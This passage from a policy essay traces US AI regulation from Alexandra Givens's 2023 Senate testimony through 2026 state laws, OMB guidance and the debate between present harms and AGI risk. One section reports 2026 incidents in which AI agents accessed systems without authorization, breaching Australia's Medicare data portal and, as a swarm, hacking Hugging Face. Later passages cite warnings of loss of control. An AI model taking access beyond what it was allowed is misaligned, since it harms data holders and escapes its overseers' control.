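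Thierer could fairly cite *Mobley* as proof that an old law can apply to a new technology without help from Congress. But the case also shows how slow that process is when the data needed to settle it are missing. That delay is a convincing argument for disclosure and basic testing. It is a weaker argument for a long annual report from every company, since Givens did not estimate what her proposals would cost or how many bad tools they would catch.

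### State laws

New York City had already passed a law much like the one Givens wanted, though only for hiring. Since July 2023, employers there who use automated hiring tools have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. Violations can cost up to $1,500 a day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). But in December 2025 state auditors found that the city had barely enforced the law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. A disclosure law like the one Givens proposed therefore also needs a regulator that checks whether companies comply.

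Colorado's broader 2024 act covered many kinds of important decisions and would have required "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI. The legislature delayed it, and it never took effect. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that a replacement law repealed it on May 14, 2026.

Colorado's new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and public benefits, which is close to Givens's list of high-risk settings. A Taiwanese news report, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* by 葉 (2026), describes its main duties. The vendor of a résumé screener would have to tell employers what the tool is for, what kinds of data trained it and where it is known to fail. An employer would have to tell applicants it was using the tool and give those it turned down a plain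 explanation within 30 days. Rejected applicants could correct wrong information or ask for a person to reconsider the decision.

These duties would help the rejected applicants Givens described, but they do not include testing for bias and reporting the results to a regulator, which was the central requirement of the federal bills. People cannot sue under the law itself. The attorney general enforces it and, until 2030, must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

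PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift in focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. This shift was Thierer's first recommendation, but the law still requires documents and notices, which is heavier regulation than he wanted.

Business and advocacy groups were still fighting over the details that autumn. The number of tools covered depends heavily on how low the threshold is for software to "materially influence" a decision. The attorney general promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjusted. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, replied that this promise was not binding. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months to comply and complained that the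 state had not published an estimate of the costs. EPIC, a privacy group, joined two consumer and children's organizations in asking for stronger rules.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law but apply only to businesses covered by California's privacy law. Connecticut moved sooner, and since October 1, 2026, employers there can't defend against a discrimination claim by blaming the AI, Mills reports. That directly addresses the shifting of blame that worried Givens.

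### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in the order he criticized Colorado's by name.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's original act in April 2026, a month before the state replaced it. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended as a result. But the state was still planning for January 1, and its draft rules kept that date.

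### The government's own AI

The committee could do most about her third group of requests. When Sinema asked how well federal agencies were handling AI, Givens saw "quite a lot of room for growth." She wanted OMB to speed up its guidance, and agencies to list the AI they used and show how they would comply. The guidance was well over a year overdue, because the AI in Government Act had given OMB 270 days to write it, a deadline that passed in September 2021.

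Matheny gave another reason to care about federal purchases, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's record. He said that if the government will buy only systems that meet certain standards, vendors will find it simplest to build all their products to those standards.

OMB issued its guidance in March 2024, after President Biden set a new deadline in an October 2023 order. The memo placed special requirements on AI that affects people's rights or safety. Before using a system that affected rights, such as one that helped decide who got a benefit, an agency had to assess its likely effects, test it in realistic conditions and look for unequal results between groups. The agency also had to tell people about adverse decisions and let them appeal to a person. Agencies that couldn't do this by December 1, 2024, had to stop using the system or get a waiver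 or an extension. A second memo that autumn covered purchasing.

This was very close to what Givens had asked for, but it lasted only about a year. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced both memos. Agencies still have to test "high-impact" AI, assess its effects, monitor it, train the people who run it and offer appeals, and they had until April 2026 to comply. The new version dropped the separate duty to find and reduce unequal results between groups, although the assessment still has to consider civil rights.

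The inventories also survived. Agencies listed about 700 uses of AI in 2023 and more than 1,700 in December 2024, including 227 that affected rights or safety. Some of that growth came from better reporting, so the totals are a poor measure of how fast agencies adopted AI. They also don't show whether the systems worked. The inventories are useful because a journalist or a lawyer can now find out that a system exists, which was often impossible with the tools in Givens's examples.

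OMB's memo was easy to replace, and Peters tried to put similar rules into law. His committee held further hearings in 2023, in May on AI in government and in September on how agencies buy it. In June 2024, he and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a bill that would have required agencies to judge the risks of an AI system before buying it and to write protections for privacy and civil rights into the contract. The committee approved the bill that summer, but the full Senate never voted on it, and it expired in January 2025. With no such law in place, the administration was free to rewrite OMB's rules three months later.

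Even if OMB's rules had been permanent, they would not have covered the worst cases in her testimony, because they bind only federal agencies. Michigan ran its own unemployment system, and states ran the home-care programs that the courts ruled against. Colorado's law covers decisions about public benefits, but Michigan would need its own law.

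## Present harms and future dangers

Peters's last question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI). He said academics and commentators had been warning about human-like AI, and that many of their stories were apocalyptic. He asked each witness what the risks were and how likely such a system was in the near future.

Givens answered first and left the likelihood to her more technical colleagues, saying, "I never want to make a prediction on a congressional panel." She said such a system would raise many of the issues government already faced, "simply supercharged," and would be harder to control because it would change so quickly. She argued that government therefore had to get the fundamentals right immediately. AI was already hurting people in their daily lives, she said, and agencies had no meaningful way to respond. Until they did, they could hardly begin on the next generation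 of problems.

Peters called this an important point, but he worried about timing. In the past, he said, people got excited about a new technology, noticed the damage later and then regulated it. He said AI was moving too fast for that, which was why he had asked about probability.

Venkatasubramanian went further than Givens. "AGI does not keep me up at night," he said, according to the committee's record. He worried about people going to jail because of an error in a machine learning system, and thought the problem would be the same if "some fancy AGI" made the error. He bet that more powerful systems would cause harms "no different" from the existing ones, and that rules written for today's systems would adjust as the technology improved.

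Matheny said he did not know how near AGI was. He named steps worth taking either way, including setting standards backed by outside tests or audits and tracking where large amounts of computing power go.

### Matheny's warnings

Matheny had sounded more alarmed at the start of the hearing, when he said that AI posed "grave security challenges for which we are currently unprepared." He meant new cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation and advanced biological weapons. In his written testimony, he said governments would find these threats hard to manage because private companies build the technology, often outside the government's security rules, and employ most of the people who can assess it. He added that intelligence agencies have no reliable way to tell malicious use from harmless use, or an accident from an attack.

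When Hassan asked about hospitals and electric grids, he said that only government programs could then carry out some kinds of hacking. If language models could write the necessary software, many more groups could do the same with much less skill. Defenders would have the same tools, and he did not know which side would gain more. He also worried about biology. AI had already helped predict how proteins fold, a very hard problem in biochemistry, and he thought it could speed up the design of pathogens as well as medicines.

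Most of his eight proposals were meant for security agencies. He wanted the Department of Homeland Security to follow AI developments that affect hacking, and the government to spend more on defenses against biological attack. He suggested treating the powerful computers used for AI as critical infrastructure, and considering rules to track where they go and how they are used. He also asked for better intelligence on foreign AI developers, and for short-term appointments and security clearances to bring outside experts into government. His other three proposals were closer to Givens's: a regulatory framework that weighs civil liberties along with security, international standards that put privacy and safety first, and safety requirements in federal contracts.

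Worries about present harms and future dangers can conflict. Matheny told Blumenthal to be especially cautious about open-sourcing large language models, or releasing them for anyone to copy and change. Blumenthal replied that open-sourcing was one way to get more transparency. More openness is nearly always better for people checking a résumé screener for bias, but people worried about weapons see a public release as a mistake that nobody can undo.

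### What her argument depends on

Givens had only a minute or two and did not set out her reasoning formally, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Advanced AI will raise many of the same issues as existing systems, in a stronger form.
2. Government agencies cannot deal properly even with the existing systems.
3. The rules and expertise they develop now will still be useful later.

Givens only implied the last of these, while Venkatasubramanian said it outright.

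The argument also assumes that an agency has enough time to learn from résumé screeners before advanced AI arrives. Thirty years would be enough, but after three the agency may still be drafting its first memo. OMB's guidance on the government's own AI took more than three years. Givens's answer therefore depends heavily on a question she declined to answer, how likely AGI was in the near future, as Peters seems to have recognized.

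Givens argued that government should deal with present harms first. She did not say that they matter more than a possible catastrophe or that advanced AI brings no new dangers, though people often read her answer that way. She spoke of "many of the issues," which leaves room for others, and one of her reasons for acting on present harms was to prepare for later systems. Venkatasubramanian came close to denying any separate danger, although he put it as a bet.

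These positions are independent of one another. Someone who thinks human extinction would be the worst possible outcome may still want to fix unemployment software first, because it is broken now and the repair is well understood. Someone else may think false fraud accusations deserve more attention than any speculative danger, and still want a few experts watching for such dangers.

### Software that fails and software that works

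Nearly all the cases Givens cited in March 2023 involved software that worked badly. Matheny mostly feared that the wrong person would use software that worked well, which does not seem to be a more severe form of the same problem.

Givens drew a similar distinction three months later, in testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee about police use of face recognition. She wrote that the technology is dangerous when it works poorly and "dangerous in an entirely different way when ..." A bad match had put an innocent man in a Georgia jail for six days. An accurate system could let the police identify everyone at a protest. She proposed accuracy standards and independent tests to address errors. She also wanted to require warrants for surveillance and limit it to serious crimes, since better accuracy would make it more effective.

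The same holds for the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models. A bias audit of a résumé screener would not reveal whether the model behind it can break into a computer network. Testing for that ability, where a high score is a bad result, requires building a realistic network, letting the model attack it, and employing people who can follow what it does.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs tests of this kind, which measure the ability that Matheny described to Hassan. Givens's hiring and benefits cases would not have prepared an agency to run such tests.

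The process does carry over. In both cases, someone independent has to test the system, the developer has to hand over enough information, and an official has to be able to act on the result. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) seems to see it this way. In its comments on a draft report by California's AI working group, it cited in a single footnote a paper on what auditors need to know about AI models and its own article on Colorado's law about automated decisions.

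### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, accessed systems without authorization. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) mentions intrusions by agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age reported that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. In July, a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

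Someone who agrees with Givens can treat these as ordinary failures, in which a company gave software too much freedom and monitored it too little. In the Medicare case, the people in charge of the data also learned of the breach months late, much as rejected applicants may never learn that a program scored them. Limits on access, constant monitoring and prompt notice are fundamentals in her sense, and they would have helped.

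But her approach begins with the setting in which someone uses a system, such as hiring or public benefits. That works for a résumé screener, which operates only where the employer uses it. Nobody had assigned these agents to decide anything about Medicare patients or Hugging Face's customers, so a law limited to high-risk settings would probably not have covered either incident. To prevent similar incidents, regulators have to consider what a model can do, regardless of how its developer intends it to be used. In this respect, the incidents are evidence against the idea that the new problems are just larger versions of the old ones.

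### State laws on frontier models

Three states have passed laws that regulate AI models themselves. The laws rely mainly on disclosure, incident reports and audits, which are the kinds of tools Givens favored.

California adopted SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and New York followed with the RAISE Act on December 19, according to *The new frontier* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The two laws initially differed a good deal, but New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring it close to California's. Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026.

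The California, New York and Illinois laws all apply to the largest AI developers. California has enforced its law since January 2026. It requires developers to publish the safety framework they follow and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the trade publication The Paypers. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of these companies, starting in 2028.

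The audits fill a large gap. When California's bill was before the legislature, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill set no particular safety standard. It only required developers to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the state has no systematic way to check the companies' statements and will have to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. New York City's law on hiring tools had a similar weakness.

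These laws would do nothing for the people in Givens's cases. The California committee's analysis defined a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and Michigan's settlement over its false fraud accusations was a small fraction of that sum. Colorado's new law on automated decisions, meanwhile, would not have applied to the break-in at Hugging Face. A state needs both kinds of law to cover these harms, and legislatures have been writing them at the same time.

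Congress might replace the state laws on frontier models. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed writing the three states' rules into federal law and then barring states from adding their own (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, combines transparency and incident reporting with regular audits by independent companies. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it would also authorize $100 million a year for the federal center that would run the system.

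### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Many people who share Givens's priorities also argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from existing harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about different risks.

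The frightening headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. In general, participants were more concerned about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about catastrophe. According to the University of Zurich, Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument. A person can worry about two things at once, and *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the result as an example of how concerns about AI usually go together. But reading a few headlines is very different from running a Senate committee, which has a limited number of hearings and staff. Time spent on superintelligence leaves less for Medicaid software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly says that the experiments leave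 open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Nobody seems to have measured these effects, which matter most for Givens's argument about what government should do first.

Even people who fear catastrophe may have a practical reason to talk about ordinary harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested different messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. They write that campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting public action.

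### Givens's position since 2023

By the time Givens testified about face recognition in June 2023, the risk of human extinction from AI had become a mainstream subject. Two weeks earlier, hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a statement comparing the risk from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Givens acknowledged in one sentence that many people were discussing long-term existential risks, without endorsing or dismissing the warnings, and then said there were "concrete issues" on which Congress could act that day.

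Her statement that October shows a clearer change. In *Statement of Alexandra Reeve Givens*, for a Senate forum on AI and innovation, Givens (2023) again asked for audits, privacy rules and protection from discrimination. She warned Congress not to let companies certify their own compliance with vague standards, and others later made almost the same criticism of California's law. But she also asked committees to write separate laws for high-risk uses, and one of her examples was "the biosecurity and national security risks of emergent frontier models." These were Matheny's subjects, which she had left out of her March testimony.

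Within eight months of the hearing, she was telling Congress that general safeguards would not be enough for frontier models. She had not reversed her priorities. The week before, CDT and almost 90 other groups had written to ask Congress to prioritize the ways AI was already affecting people. But she no longer presented work on frontier models as something that had to wait.

In November 2026, three days after the midterm elections, Tech Policy Press published *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy*, a discussion that included Givens (Hendrix, 2026). Asked what would endure from the results, she talked about the cost of living and about people who felt that neither the economy nor the government worked for them. She also said that the public kept hearing about a "massive transformation" while lawmakers sat idly by without providing meaningful guardrails. Her 2023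 complaint had been that agencies could not respond to existing harms, and she was now also criticizing the lack of preparation for changes still to come.

### The debate in late 2026

Others still argue for putting present harms first, often more sharply than Givens did. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) advises readers to treat AI executives' apocalyptic talk as misdirection. He writes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic describe an existential threat as though they were bystanders and someone else should prevent it. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest that the companies may want a slowdown because they are burning through money, and ask why Congress doesn't just use existing laws. Marwick wants Congress to build up regulators' capacity, pass a privacy law and give researchers access to companies' data,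 proposals that would have fit in Givens's 2023 testimony.

On the other side, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and safely, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Experts surveyed in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* ranked dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks among the five risks likely to do the most severe harm over the next five years. They also put false information in the top five, so they did not split neatly between those worried about present harms and those worried about future dangers.

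Barrett has a point about the executives, who could slow down their own companies. But their motives are little evidence of whether the danger is real, and some of the people warning of it have no product to sell. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly.

On September 30, 2026, Kokotajlo testified to a subcommittee of the Senate committee that had heard Givens. Josh Hawley, one of the Republicans absent from her hearing, chaired it. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said that AI already writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which are now trying to automate the rest of their research. If they succeed, he said, people will depend on AI's explanations to understand what is going on, while everything happens ever faster. About a thousand agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging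 Face, and he expected future swarms to be hundreds of times larger.

He and Givens would agree that agencies are badly prepared, but they differ over how long the agencies have to get ready, a question she passed to her colleagues in 2023. The day before Kokotajlo testified, companies signed a White House accord that includes the independent audits Matheny had wanted, but it is voluntary, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports. Kokotajlo estimated a chance of about 50 percent that companies will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, the year Illinois's first mandatory audits are due.
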